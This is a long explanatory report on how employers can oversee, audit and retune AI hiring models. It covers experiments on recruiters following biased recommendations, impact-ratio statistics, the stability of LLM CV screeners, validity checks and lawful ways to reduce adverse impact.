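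Some participants took an implicit-association test before they screened the CVs, and the rest took it afterwards. People taking the test sort words and pictures as fast as they can, and their reaction times indicate how strongly they associate, say, white people with high status. Many employers use such tests in unconscious-bias training. Wilson and colleagues report that taking the test first raised the selection of candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job by 13 per cent.

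The 13 per cent describes only a trend, because the order of the two tasks interacted significantly with the status of the job, but no comparison between particular groups was significant. The significant interaction also did not involve the AI's recommendations, so the test may have made choices a little less stereotyped in general without making anyone better at resisting a biased model. People's scores on the test did not predict their decisions either.

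The experiment has other limits. The most important is that the participants were not professional recruiters, although hiring experience made no difference in the exploratory analysis. All the candidates were men, the AI was simulated, and participants received the same fee however well they chose. The qualified candidates were equally good by design, which makes the experiment a clean measure of bias but puts participants in a difficult position, because the recommendation worked as a tie-breaker and nothing in any CV contradicted it.

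### When checking is not worth the effort

Fabrizio Dell'Acqua of Harvard Business School had earlier used a simple model of effort, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, to examine why a conscientious professional might stop checking. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to a recruiter, and reading a file closely always reveals the right answer but takes effort valued at *C*. The recruiter will read closely only if the probability that the applicant is good, given the machine's score, lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. If *C* is 0.1, an applicant with a 95 per cent chance of being good gets no scrutiny. In theory, a more precise machine can therefore lead to worse decisions, because it moves more of these probabilities towards 0 or 1, and the recruiter then reads fewer files and misses the machine's remaining errors.

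He tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each judged 44 applications for a software job on mathematical ability alone. The first 12 applications were for practice. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew which applicants were good at it. Some recruiters worked without AI. He gave others a model that was right about 75 per cent of the time, about 85 per cent of the time or almost always, and told them how accurate their model was.

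Recruiters followed the 85 per cent model about 74 per cent of the time and the 75 per cent model about 53 per cent of the time. They spent around 30 seconds on each application with the 75 per cent model, compared with around 19 seconds with the 85 per cent model and 20 seconds without AI. They put in less effort with the better model, as his theory predicted.

The effect on recruiters' accuracy was smaller than popular accounts suggest. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes a retelling from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, in which recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than recruiters with low-quality AI or none. Dell'Acqua's estimates do not support the claim that they did worse than recruiters without AI. Recruiters without AI were right 72 per cent of the time, and the stronger model raised this by about 2 percentage points and the weaker one by about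 3. The difference in accuracy between the two models was far from statistically significant, though it was borderline on a finer measure that accounted for recruiters' confidence.

Recruiters with the stronger model were right about 74 per cent of the time, but would have been right about 85 per cent of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. Their overrides therefore introduced more errors than they removed. With the weaker model, they were right about 75 per cent of the time, roughly the same as the model alone. Even recruiters who knew that their model was right in more than 99 per cent of cases went against its recommendations about 15 per cent of the time. Inattention was therefore only part of the problem, because recruiters also overrode correct recommendations.

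Dell'Acqua's experiment measured accuracy, not disparities between groups, so it cannot show whether the overrides would have made a biased shortlist fairer. It does show that overrides can be mistakes, so some of the recruiter overrides that an employer counts as proof of oversight may be wrong.

### Recruiters who could keep searching

The most favourable evidence for candidate-level review comes from recruiters doing their normal work at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, which also acts as a recruitment agency. Its recruiters search a database of over 180,000 CVs and contact suitable people about a vacancy. In 2023 Jobindex introduced an algorithm that recommends 100 candidates at the start of each search. Recruiters may work through the list and then search for more people, or skip it and search on their own.

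Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 of these jobs, completed between April 2023 and July 2025. Recruiters used the list in 37,070 jobs and skipped it in 21,695. For recruiters using the list, recruiters working without it, and the algorithm alone, they divided the rate at which available women were selected by the rate for available men. This parity ratio resembles the impact ratio, but the women's rate is always the numerator, so the ratio exceeds 1 when women are selected at a higher rate than men. For the algorithm alone, they calculated what the ratio would have been if Jobindex had automatically contacted the algorithm's top candidates for each job, in the same number as the recruiter actually contacted.

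| Candidates contacted | Parity ratio |
|---|---|
| Algorithm's top candidates, with no recruiter | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who used the list, all contacts | 0.854 |
| – their contacts from the list | 0.791 |
| – their contacts from searching afterwards | 0.876 |

Kaya and Bogers found that recruiters who used the list contacted a more balanced group than the algorithm would have, and a slightly more balanced one than recruiters who ignored it. In jobs where recruiters used the list, balance improved at each step, with a ratio of 0.734 for the candidates they saw, 0.783 for those whose CVs they opened and 0.854 for those they contacted.

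Despite the large dataset, the difference between jobs where recruiters used the list and jobs where they skipped it may not be due to the list. Recruiters chose whether to use it for each job, often based on the job's industry and how difficult the job seemed. The parity ratio also varied widely by occupation, averaging 0.37 among contacted candidates in telecommunications and 3.19 in hairdressing and personal care. If recruiters tended to use the list for occupations in which women do relatively well, the combined ratio for those jobs would be higher even if the list had no effect.

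The algorithm's results suggest that something like this happened. Its top candidates had a ratio of 0.710 in jobs where recruiters used the list and 0.699 across all jobs, which implies roughly 0.68 in jobs where they skipped it. The two sets of jobs therefore seem to have differed by about 0.03 before any recruiter made a choice, and the difference to be explained is only 0.041. Kaya and Bogers report that difference as statistically significant but give its size as 0.063, which is the gap between 0.876 and 0.813. The improvement over the algorithm alone is much larger and doesn't depend on this comparison, because the ratio rose from 0.710 to 0.854 within the same jobs.

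The ratio is also only a loose measure of fairness, because it compares the people contacted with everyone whose CV was available, not with those qualified for the job. The researchers inferred many candidates' gender from first names and could not tell who was eventually hired. One of the researchers, Mesut Kaya, works for Jobindex. None of this makes the results wrong, but they come from one Danish company that studied its own system.

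Jobindex did not retrain its algorithm in those 27 months, which matters at least as much for an employer that wants to rely on its recruiters. Recruiters corrected many thousands of lists, but the same model kept producing new ones. The algorithm's top candidates became slightly more balanced over time, which Kaya and Bogers attribute to changes in the CV database.

### Why the results differ

In Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, the University of Washington team argues that policies calling for a human in the loop fall short. Kaya and Bogers, by contrast, think their findings highlight the importance of human oversight. Both conclusions can be right about the kind of review each team observed.

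Participants in the University of Washington study could choose only from five CVs, and those in the Joint Research Centre study only from pairs. If the model favoured the wrong people, participants could reject its advice but could not look for someone it had overlooked. Jobindex's recruiters could search the whole database, and their most balanced contacts came from their own searches after they had seen the algorithm's list. When they only picked from the list, their ratio was 0.791, which was better than the algorithm's but lower than that of colleagues who had ignored the list. An employer whose recruiters see only the top 200 of 1,000 applicants has a review process closer to the one that produced 0.791 than to the one that produced 0.876.

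Even so, Jobindex recruiters improved on the algorithm when they picked from its list, whereas the American participants copied moderate bias almost exactly. The difference between the tasks may also explain this. A Jobindex recruiter chooses perhaps 20 people from 100 who differ in experience and skills, so the CVs give reasons to prefer some over others. The American participants chose among four equally good candidates, so only the recommendation separated them.

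Across the three studies, people did not correct a bias more often when they could see it. The European professionals had a warning and could see the marks for gender, yet followed the biased model as often as the fair one. The Americans could have worked out the severe bias from the names on the CVs, but they resisted it only a little. Jobindex hides names, photographs and gender in its search results, yet the balance improved there. Kaya and Bogers suggest that recruiters may have been aiming for diversity, perhaps without realising it. But recruiters who cannot see gender can hardly correct for it reliably, so much of the improvement may have been a by-product of reading CVs closely and searching more widely.

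That explanation makes the Jobindex result encouraging but fragile. If recruiters improved the balance without seeing the imbalance, they also had no way to notice when they failed to improve it. Kaya and Bogers found large swings from month to month, and they think a plausible cause is heavier workloads, when the agency tells recruiters to spend less time on each job.

The reviewers' own preferences also differed between studies. Without AI, the American participants showed no preference by race, so a biased model could only make their choices worse. The Jobindex recruiters were more balanced than the algorithm they checked, while many of the European professionals had preferences of their own that a fair model only partly removed. The effect of reviewing individual recommendations therefore depends on whether the recruiter or the model is more biased, and in which direction.

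### Why a disparity does not appear in any single file

Even attentive, unprejudiced and skilled recruiters with plenty of time would miss the fault in the ranker that passes 120 of 500 men and 80 of 500 women.

One of the rejected women scored 68, and the cut-off is 70. The ranker took off 4 points because she spent 14 months out of work after having a child. A recruiter who opens her file sees a decent CV, a gap in employment and a score just below the cut-off. Of two men with the same score, one may lack a certificate and the other may have changed jobs too often. All three rejections look defensible, and even if the software prints its reasons, "gap in employment" reads like an ordinary criticism. The recruiter might disagree with it in this case and override the ranker. But someone has to compare hundreds of files with one another and with later performance to discover that the deduction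 falls mostly on women and does not predict who will be good at the job.

A recruiter who reads the whole shortlist still cannot tell whether the impact ratio is 0.67 or 1, because the ratio also depends on the 800 rejected applicants, whom she never sees. The shortlist contains 80 women and 120 men, chosen from 500 applicants of each sex, which gives a ratio of 0.67. If 400 women and 600 men had applied instead, the same shortlist would have included 20 per cent of each group, and the ratio would be 1. The 200 files she reads could be identical in both cases.

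The imbalance is harder to notice if the employer divides the work. Ten recruiters who check 20 files each will see about eight women and twelve men. If the ranker ignored gender and picked from equal numbers of men and women, a batch of 20 would still contain eight women or fewer about a quarter of the time, so none of the ten has reason to raise an alarm. Across the whole shortlist, an imbalance at least this large against women would occur by chance only about once in a thousand times. The evidence is strong only when somebody adds up the batches and knows who applied.

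Individual corrections hardly affect the figures either. If a recruiter reverses one woman's rejection, the number of women who pass rises from 80 to 81 and the impact ratio from 0.667 to 0.675. If the same number of men pass, the recruiter would have to reverse 16 women's rejections to reach four-fifths, and would have to find those women below the cut-off, where recruiters normally have no reason to look.

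A careful recruiter can catch errors that are visible in an applicant's file. She may notice that the software lost half of a two-column CV, recommended a warehouse supervisor for a nursing post, or wrote a summary mentioning a degree the applicant does not have. These errors matter to the people concerned, and a review of averages could easily miss them if they are rare. Individual files generally do not reveal disparities. The exception is a model that uses gender openly and displays the marks it gives, as the generic model did in the European experiment. One file is then enough to reveal the cause, though not how many people it affects. An employer is more likely to face a proxy such as the employment gap, which looks like a legitimate reason for a recommendation.

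An employer could give recruiters what the files leave out, such as a running count of who applies, who passes and for whom they override the model's recommendation. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's summary of its experiment, similarly recommends monitoring outcomes continuously and giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases. A recruiter who studies those figures has begun to review the model, and she needs a way to get it changed.

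## Auditing and retuning a hiring model

To get a hiring model improved, a reviewer has to find out what is wrong with it. A low impact ratio does not identify the fault, which may lie in the outcome the employer chose to predict, the model's inputs, the records used to build it or the cut-off. The reviewer therefore starts with the job, then examines the model's design, data and results, and repeats the main tests after any change. The first steps are mostly reading and argument, but they can expose faults that no later statistic would.

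Suppose a travel company uses a CV ranker to fill customer-service jobs. In one year 1,000 men and 800 women apply, and the ranker passes 300 of the men and 180 of the women. One of its inputs is the number of months an applicant has spent out of work, which the developer regarded as a sign of unreliability.

### Purpose and job analysis

Bank supervisors wanted model development to begin with a clear statement of purpose, according to the FDIC's version of the 2011 guidance. The travel company could use "Rank applicants by how well they are likely to solve customers' problems after training", because it can measure that outcome. This statement also excludes other uses, such as choosing team leaders. "Find the best applicants" would be too vague for anyone to check whether the ranker had succeeded.

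The choice of outcome can decide whether a test looks useful at all. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied a test that 15 firms used for low-skilled service jobs and that rated each applicant green, yellow or red. Among workers who had since left, greens had stayed 12 days longer on average than yellows, and yellows 18 days longer than reds. But where the firms recorded hourly output, it was about the same for all three colours. An employer that wanted people to stay had a useful test, while one that wanted faster workers had little reason to buy it. (Managers may have hired only the most capable reds, which would hide some of the test's power.)

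A job analysis establishes what people in the job do and which knowledge and skills they need. For the travel company, someone would watch agents at work and ask supervisors where new recruits struggle. The resulting list might include clear writing, accuracy with bookings and patience with angry customers. It is unlikely to include an unbroken employment record, so the developer would need to explain why the model uses one.

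Written requirements still leave room for disagreement. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) asked 15 experts in fields such as medicine, law and education to check sets of invented CVs in which some candidates were meant to be better qualified. The experts' average agreement was 81 per cent. If specialists disagree on roughly one comparison in five, a reviewer should not expect a model to get every comparison right.

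### Design and data

To check conceptual soundness, the reviewer asks why each input should predict the outcome and what else it might measure. Months out of work might reflect unreliability, but they might equally reflect childcare, illness or a factory closure. The supervisors expected a comparison with alternative theories and support from published research at this point, so a correlation in last year's data is not enough on its own.

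Sometimes an afternoon of reading documents gives a reviewer enough reason to reject a model. Two commercial personality tools, Humantic AI and Crystal, scored job applicants on the traits of a questionnaire called DiSC. As Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) point out in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, the company that produces DiSC specifically warns against using it to screen applicants.

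She also looks for proxies, which are inputs that stand in for a protected characteristic. Donoho's checklist for Duane Morris gives postcodes, first names, universities, credit history and hobbies as examples. If the model is too complicated to read, she can change one input for every applicant and score them again. Setting months out of work to zero for all 1,800 applicants would show how much that input affects scores and which applicants it affects. A language model has no fixed list of inputs, so she has to vary the CV or the instructions instead.

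If a ranker is trained on a company's past hires, its data may include few women, or few women who stayed long enough for anyone to rate them. Brookings advises auditors to check whether the training data include many successful hires from different groups, and to examine how the developer handled missing values, outliers and excluded records. A developer who drops every CV with an incomplete work history as routine cleaning removes most of the evidence about people with employment breaks.

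A reviewer's access determines how much of this she can check. Brookings compares two early audits of hiring vendors. One covered only the documents for a single HireVue assessment. In the other, at Pymetrics, auditors examined documents, data and source code for seven models and ran artificial data through the code to stress-test it. Only the second kind of access would reveal the missing work histories. The employer also has to record applicants' protected characteristics and keep them apart from the training data, as Donoho recommends. Without those records, it cannot calculate an impact ratio.

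### Stability under trivial changes

Two versions of a CV that differ only in wording or layout should get nearly the same score. A score that depends on the file format cannot be a very good measure of ability, though even a perfectly stable score may be worthless. A reviewer can test for stability fairly easily, without seeing any code.

In 2020 and 2021, Rhea and colleagues showed how to audit a hiring model. They collected CVs and LinkedIn profiles from 94 graduate students, submitted them to Humantic AI and Crystal in different forms, and measured how closely the scores agreed. They required a correlation of at least 0.90, a textbook minimum for tests used to decide about individuals, and preferred 0.95. When they submitted the same CVs to Crystal as PDFs and as plain text, the correlations for two of its four traits were below the minimum, at 0.82 and 0.83. Two people scored about twice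 as high on "steadiness" with a PDF as with plain text, and two others scored about half as high.

Humantic AI's scores were stable across file formats, but the correlations between its scores with and without a link to the applicant's LinkedIn profile were only 0.08 to 0.69. The two sets of scores were four months apart, which may explain part of the change. Crystal's median for each trait hardly changed in any of the tests, so a reviewer who compared only averages would have found nothing wrong. The software subscriptions cost the researchers about $3,000.

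Language models have a similar problem. In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote five versions of each candidate's CV: the original, a wordier version, one in paragraphs, one with AI-polished prose and one with the kind of disorder that file conversion produces. An automatic check removed five of the 510 CVs because they had lost or gained evidence. The models scored each CV separately, and the researchers then compared candidates in pairs.

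Depending on the model, between 28.5 and 45.6 per cent of these comparisons came out differently when only the presentation changed. The most accurate model, Llama-3.1-8B, gave the stronger candidate the higher score in 78 per cent of pairs, yet 29.6 per cent of its comparisons changed. Two keyword matchers changed their results in only 4 or 5 per cent of comparisons, but they were nearly useless because they put the stronger candidate ahead in fewer than half of the pairs.

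These percentages overstate the number of outright reversals, because Chen and Xiao also count changes from a tie to a slight preference. They tested small models from 2024, well behind what a vendor could use two years later. Roy and colleagues found a different kind of instability in four much larger models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When shown two CVs together, all four models chose the stronger one more often if it came second, and two of them chose it less than half the time if it came first.

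Roy and colleagues also added Indian surnames to the CVs, some associated with protected castes and tribes and some not, and found no significant difference overall. But individual scores sometimes diverged sharply. One model scored the same weakened CV 55 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy, and other gaps ran in the opposite direction. The researchers picked out these cases afterwards, so we can't tell from them how common such gaps are. They do show that differences can cancel out in a group average and still affect individual candidates.

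An employer can build its own version of these tests. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword and reorder CVs without adding or removing qualifications, keeping the same number of roles and the length within 10 per cent. If such rewording typically moves the travel company's scores by 5 points, a cut-off of 70 separates applicants scoring 68 and 72 largely by luck. The company could convert all CVs to one plain format, score each one separately, average several runs and send everyone near the cut-off to a recruiter.

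### Adverse impact

The travel company's ranker passes 30 per cent of men and 22.5 per cent of women, so the impact ratio is 0.75, below the four-fifths mark. If women had passed at the men's rate, 240 of them would have reached a recruiter instead of 180. To judge whether chance could explain the gap, the reviewer calculates a two-proportion *z*:

*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) ÷ √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)]

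*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the selection rates for men and women, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of men and women who applied, and *p* is the selection rate for all applicants. Of the 1,800 applicants, 480 pass, so *p* is about 0.267 and the square root is about 0.021. Dividing the gap of 0.075 by 0.021 gives a *z* of about 3.6. Statisticians usually call a value beyond 1.96 in either direction significant. If the ranker had the same underlying pass rate for both sexes, a gap this large would occur in about one in 3,000 samples.

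A smaller employer with a tenth of the applicants might pass 30 of 100 men and 18 of 80 women. The ratio is still 0.75, but *z* is only about 1.1, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in four. If two more women had passed, the ratio would have been above four-fifths.

The travel company can conclude that its gap is very unlikely to be due to chance and that it should look for the cause. It cannot conclude that the ranker discriminates unlawfully, because the men may have had more relevant experience, and the calculation does not show which input is responsible. The smaller employer can conclude very little, because a 95 per cent confidence interval for its impact ratio runs from about 0.45 to 1.24. Its ranker may disadvantage women much more than its ratio of 0.75 suggests, or it may slightly favour them. It would be a mistake to treat the result as a pass.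 The employer could get more data by adding applicants from other months, provided nobody has changed the ranker in the meantime, or by running the ranker on old applications.

In very large samples, by contrast, even a small gap can be statistically significant. If 100,000 men and 100,000 women applied, and 30 per cent of the men and 29 per cent of the women passed, *z* would be about 4.9 even though the impact ratio would be 0.97. The reviewer therefore needs the ratio to judge how large a gap is and *z* to judge how confident she can be that it exists.

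She repeats the calculation for each protected group and type of vacancy, since a good overall figure can hide a problem in one of them. But even when there are no real differences, about one comparison in 20 will exceed 1.96 by chance. In 40 comparisons, she should expect about two false alarms, so she should check any result above 1.96 against new applicants before anyone alters the model. A bias audit required by law may report only the ratios, without testing whether the scores predict anything.

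### Validity and the missing outcomes

The usual statistical test of validity is the correlation between applicants' scores and their later performance. Campion (2025), in *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning*, reviews nearly 20 published studies and finds that machine-learning scores predict performance about as well as mental ability tests do. The machine-learning scores typically correlate with performance at about 0.20, or 0.40 after statistical corrections. An uncorrected 0.20 is useful but modest, since roughly 56 of every 100 people with above-average scores would be above-average performers, compared with 44 of every 100 with below-average scores.

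An employer with too few hires for a correlation can try to show content validity instead, by linking what the model scores to what the job requires. A work sample in which applicants answer an angry customer's email is clearly linked to the travel company's job, while a count of months out of work is not. Roy and colleagues' results suggest also checking whether a language model detects if a CV meets the job's requirements. When they removed required qualifications from CVs and asked models to mark each one as present or absent, the detection rate ranged from 87 per cent for the best model to 26 per cent for the worst.

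Correlations in hiring also leave out everyone the employer rejected, at least 1,320 applicants a year at the travel company. If the ranker underrates people with long employment breaks, the company won't hire them and so won't have the performance data that would reveal the error.

Li, Raymond and Bergman (2024), in *Hiring as Exploration*, faced this problem with a Fortune 500 company's applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. They knew who had received and accepted a job offer only among the applicants the company had interviewed. They first compared high scorers with low scorers within that group. They then estimated results for the whole pool by giving extra weight to interviewed applicants who resembled the people the company usually turned away. That method works only if recruiters knew little that the records leave out, which is plausible here because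 recruiters saw much the same CVs as the researchers and had not met the applicants.

Their third approach took advantage of the company's random assignment of applicants to screeners, some of whom were stricter than others. If strict screeners were good at spotting talent, the applicants they let through should have done better than those let through by lenient screeners. They did no better, so the extra strictness had apparently not identified better applicants.

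Li and colleagues used these methods to compare the company's recruiters with two algorithms. A conventional algorithm chose the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. An exploring algorithm gave extra credit to applicants whose chances it was uncertain about, to learn from the results.

| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Estimated share of interviewees hired |
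|---|---|---|
| Company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Conventional algorithm | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 27% |

Both algorithms found far more people whom the company wanted to hire than its recruiters did, but the conventional one more than halved the share of interviewees who were Black or Hispanic. A reviewer who saw only its 32 per cent success rate would probably have recommended it. The exploring algorithm's success rate was 5 percentage points lower, but its share of Black and Hispanic interviewees was nearly six times as high as the conventional one's.

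The outcome in that study was being hired, which depends on interviewers' opinions and on whether the applicant accepts. Li and colleagues had performance ratings for only a small subset of the people hired. Those ratings favoured the algorithms, but they are weak evidence. The travel company could take an idea from the study and interview a small random sample of applicants from below the cut-off each year, then hire the good ones. This would slowly fill the gap in its records.

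Even for people it hires, an employer may be measuring the wrong thing. If the travel company's supervisors give lower ratings to agents who refuse late shifts, parents will get lower ratings regardless of their skill with customers. The scores of a ranker that penalises employment breaks would then correlate with the ratings and look valid, because the same prejudice affects both. A model applies a rule learned from biased ratings as consistently as any other rule, so Campion's claim that machine learning "is incapable of subjectivity and bias" is true only in the sense that a model is consistent. The reviewer should therefore also compare scores with a measure that depends less on opinion, such as the share of customers who had to call again about the same problem.

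### Monitoring and overrides

Once a model was in use, the supervisors expected banks to keep checking that its data was accurate, log every change to its code, and repeat tests such as those for stability. They also expected banks to benchmark the model, which means comparing it with an alternative. The travel company could benchmark its ranker against a simple points system based on the job analysis, and investigate when the two disagreed more than usual.

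A vendor's switch to a new language model needs particular attention. For each model they tested, Roy and colleagues looked for the cut-off on a 100-point scale that best matched the model's own yes-or-no recommendations. It ranged from 53 for one model to 73 for two others. An employer that kept its cut-off at 70 after such a switch could pass many more or far fewer applicants without intending to. The change would show up fairly quickly in selection rates. A change in impact ratios would take longer to detect, because the travel company gets only about 150 applicants a month, a sample as inconclusive as the smaller employer's.

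Recruiters' overrides are another source of evidence. The supervisors wanted banks to evaluate the reasons for overrides and track how the overridden cases turned out. They treated frequent or successful overrides as a sign that a model needed revision.

Hoffman and colleagues' study of the green, yellow and red test gives a reason to doubt that frequent overrides are a sign of a faulty model. After the 15 firms introduced the test, their managers could still hire whomever they liked. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while passing over a green one, or a red while passing over a yellow or green. The data covered 445 managers and about 91,000 people hired after testing began. Managers who made more exceptions ended up with workers who left sooner, even when their applicants had similar test scores. Where the firms recorded output, these managers'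 hires were no more productive, so the managers had apparently not given up longer tenure to get more productive workers.

If managers had overruled the test only when they had information it lacked, more exceptions should have led to better hires. Hoffman and colleagues conclude that managers often overruled it because they were biased or mistaken. But the researchers could not see job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would look as if she had overruled the test. Exceptions were not randomly assigned either, and some managers may have had unusually weak green applicants. The researchers tried to account for both problems but could not rule them out completely.

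The supervisors' rule and the study are compatible if the employer looks at the results of overrides as well as how often they happen. Frequent overrides suggest a fault in the model if they lead to better hires, but a problem with the people making them if they lead to worse ones. In the second case, retuning the model to agree with the overrides would make it worse. A lack of overrides proves little, because recruiters may be approving everything without reading it.

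The comparison is possible in only one direction, though. The company can see how a rejected applicant performs if a recruiter rescues her and she is hired, but it usually can't see how a recommended applicant would have performed if a recruiter turns her down. Suppose the travel company's recruiters rescued 60 applicants with employment breaks last year, the company hired 30 of them, and those 30 now solve customers' problems as well as their colleagues do. That gives the reviewer good reason to ask what happens if the ranker ignores breaks altogether. It does not show that everyone with an employment break would do well, because the recruiters presumably picked the most promising of the rejected applicants.

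### Retuning within the law

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against discrimination at work, forbids employers from lowering the cut-off for women to raise the impact ratio. As Donoho notes, employers may not adjust scores, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress added this ban in 1991 to stop race norming, the practice of scoring people relative to others of their own race.

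If the cut-off were 70 for men and 66 for women, a man who scored 68 would fail and a woman with the same score would pass, only because of their sex. The law protects individuals from worse treatment because of their sex, so a better balance between the groups would not excuse failing him.

The travel company can, however, remove a weakly job-related input for everyone. Its reviewer has the developer drop "months out of work" from the ranker's inputs and rescore all 1,800 applications, with the cut-off set so that 480 people still pass. Now 280 men and 200 women pass. Both the old and new versions of the ranker give the same score to a man and a woman with the same qualifications. The reviewer used data about sex to find the problem, but the ranker does not use sex to score anyone.

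To check whether the change made the model worse at predicting performance, she rescores the original applications of 240 agents hired in earlier years and compares both sets of scores with the agents' performance. She also tries a version of the model without years of experience, another input on which men tend to score higher.

| Version of the ranker | Men passed | Women passed | Impact ratio | *z* | Correlation with performance |
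|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 300 | 180 | 0.75 | 3.6 | 0.21 |
| Without months out of work | 280 | 200 | 0.89 | 1.4 | 0.20 |
| Without months out of work or years of experience | 270 | 210 | 0.97 | 0.4 | 0.12 |

Removing months out of work closes more than half of the gap and seems to lose almost none of the correlation. Removing experience as well closes nearly all of the gap but loses over 40 per cent of the original correlation, so the company would have a reasonable case for keeping experience. That case would be weaker if she found the correlation only with supervisors' ratings and not with repeat calls.

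These figures are imprecise. If the first two versions' scores correlate at 0.95, then with 240 agents the true change in validity could be anything from a loss of about 0.05 to a gain of about 0.03. The records also come only from people who passed the original ranker. They include some men like those who would now miss the cut-off, but hardly any of the women who would newly pass, so the test probably underestimates the gain from the change.

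This comparison is a small search for a less discriminatory alternative. In a fuller search, a developer can remove inputs, predict a different outcome, give under-represented groups more weight in the training data, or use another type of model. Donoho would allow only neutral techniques that do not amount to quotas or race norming. The employer then compares all the versions on the same applicants and records why it chose one and rejected the rest. The best of many versions may rank first partly by luck, so the final comparison should use applicants whose data was not used in the search.

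Campion's review suggests that changing how existing scores are combined will not achieve much by itself. When researchers used algorithms to combine scores in ways that reduced group differences, adverse impact fell only slightly, and validity also fell slightly. One study got better results by adding a model that scored descriptions of applicants' past experience. The model picked up skills that the other measures had missed, which both improved prediction and reduced adverse impact. The travel company might therefore gain more from adding a short customer-email exercise than from removing a third or fourth input.

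A change that helps one group can harm another. Suppose that after dropping months out of work, the developer lets the software recalculate the weights of the remaining inputs, and it puts more weight on recent computer courses. Women's results improve as before. But among the 600 applicants aged 40 or over, the number who pass falls from 156 to 126, while among the 1,200 younger ones it rises from 324 to 354. The impact ratio for older applicants drops from 0.96 to 0.71. A reviewer who checked only women's results would miss this, so reviewers have to recalculate every ratio after every change. The developer could leave the other weights as they were, or ask whether computer courses belong in the ranker at all.

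### Revalidation

The 2011 guidance called for new validation after a material change to a model. The supervisors recommended running the original and adjusted models in parallel and testing both against actual results. If the adjusted model did not outperform the original, they thought it probably needed more changes, or even a complete redesign, before it replaced the original.

Hiring needs a different standard, because a model changed to reduce adverse impact may be worth adopting even if it predicts performance no better than before. The travel company should decide in advance how much validity it is willing to lose, and what improvement in the ratios would justify the loss. If it waits until the results are in, whoever prefers the old ranker can always find the loss too large. (If the vendor refuses to make the change, the company can only alter how it uses the ranker or stop using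 it.)

Before the new version goes live, the reviewer repeats the stability tests and checks the ratios on people who have applied since she chose it. For the next few months, the company can run both versions on every application and have recruiters consider anyone either version passes. Recruiters would read a few dozen more CVs than usual, but the company would hire some people the old version would have rejected, and a year later it could compare their work with that of other hires.

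## Competence to find a model's faults

The hospital group's auditors in the earlier example noticed that their CV ranker passed too few women, but they blamed first names, which the ranker had never used. They lacked competence, which for a reviewer means the ability to find a model's faults and judge how much each one matters. If a reviewer gives the vendor an unranked list of forty faults, the vendor may fix a minor one, such as the date format, and leave a serious one, such as the deduction for employment breaks.

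A job title is weak evidence of this ability. Greg Kirczenow of RBC told RBC Borealis that people assume anyone with a statistics degree can quickly become an expert in machine learning, but he has found the learning curve steep. He looks for people at the same level as the developers they will challenge. General AI literacy is not enough either. Someone can know that models pick up bias from their data and still be unable to tell whether a particular ranker is biased. Similarly, a recruiter may be skilled at filtering and exporting the ranker's results without knowing whether the scores are right.

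### Three bodies of knowledge

Campion says that employers who use machine learning in hiring need to understand machine learning, personnel selection and employment law. He considers personnel selection more important than machine learning, which many staff need to understand only at a basic level. A reviewer needs all three, as well as statistics, because each can reveal faults that the others would not.

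*Personnel selection* is the study of how to measure people's abilities and predict their work. Suppose a developer trains a ranker on 10,000 old applications, each marked "interviewed" or "rejected". As Campion points out, recruiters often skim 100 applications, pick a handful to interview and never study the rest. Most of the "rejected" labels would then mean only that nobody read the CV properly, and the ranker would have learned what hurried recruiters notice. A statistician might miss this problem, because the file is complete, the ranker predicts the labels well, and nothing in the data shows how carefully each CV was read. The reviewer has to know how recruiters work, or think to ask them.

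*Statistics and machine learning* are needed for a different kind of fault. Suppose a vendor reports that its scores correlate at 0.50 with job performance among 240 employees. The model is an ordinary regression with 60 inputs, and the vendor fitted it to the same 240 people. If all 60 inputs were random noise, the share of the variation in performance that the model appeared to explain would still be, on average,

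*R*² = *k* ÷ (*n* − 1)

where *k* is the number of inputs and *n* the number of employees. Here that is 60 divided by 239, or about 0.25, and its square root is a correlation of about 0.50. The vendor's result is therefore what a worthless model would produce. A selection specialist might find 0.50 suspicious, since 0.20 is more typical, but it takes some statistics to explain the figure and to insist on a test with employees the vendor did not use to build the model.

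*Employment law* can rule out a change that looks good on every statistical measure. A data scientist who has to raise the impact ratio for women might convert each applicant's score into a rank among applicants of the same sex. The ratio would rise to about 1, and the correlation with performance might hardly change. But American law forbids adjusting scores by sex or race. Campion thinks information technology professionals are more likely to make this mistake because they don't know discrimination law, and they are also often the people who sell the models.

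Few people know all three subjects well, so an employer usually needs a team. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* notes that overseers are typically either experts in the field where the AI is used or specialists trained to detect AI failures, and a hiring model needs both. Two people may be enough, since Campion says that selection experts, most of them industrial and organisational psychologists, usually know employment law as well. But a team can still miss a fault when finding it takes more than one member's knowledge. For example, a lawyer may not ask how the model scales its scores, and a data scientist may not think it worth mentioning. Each member therefore has to know enough about the other subjects to recognise when to ask.

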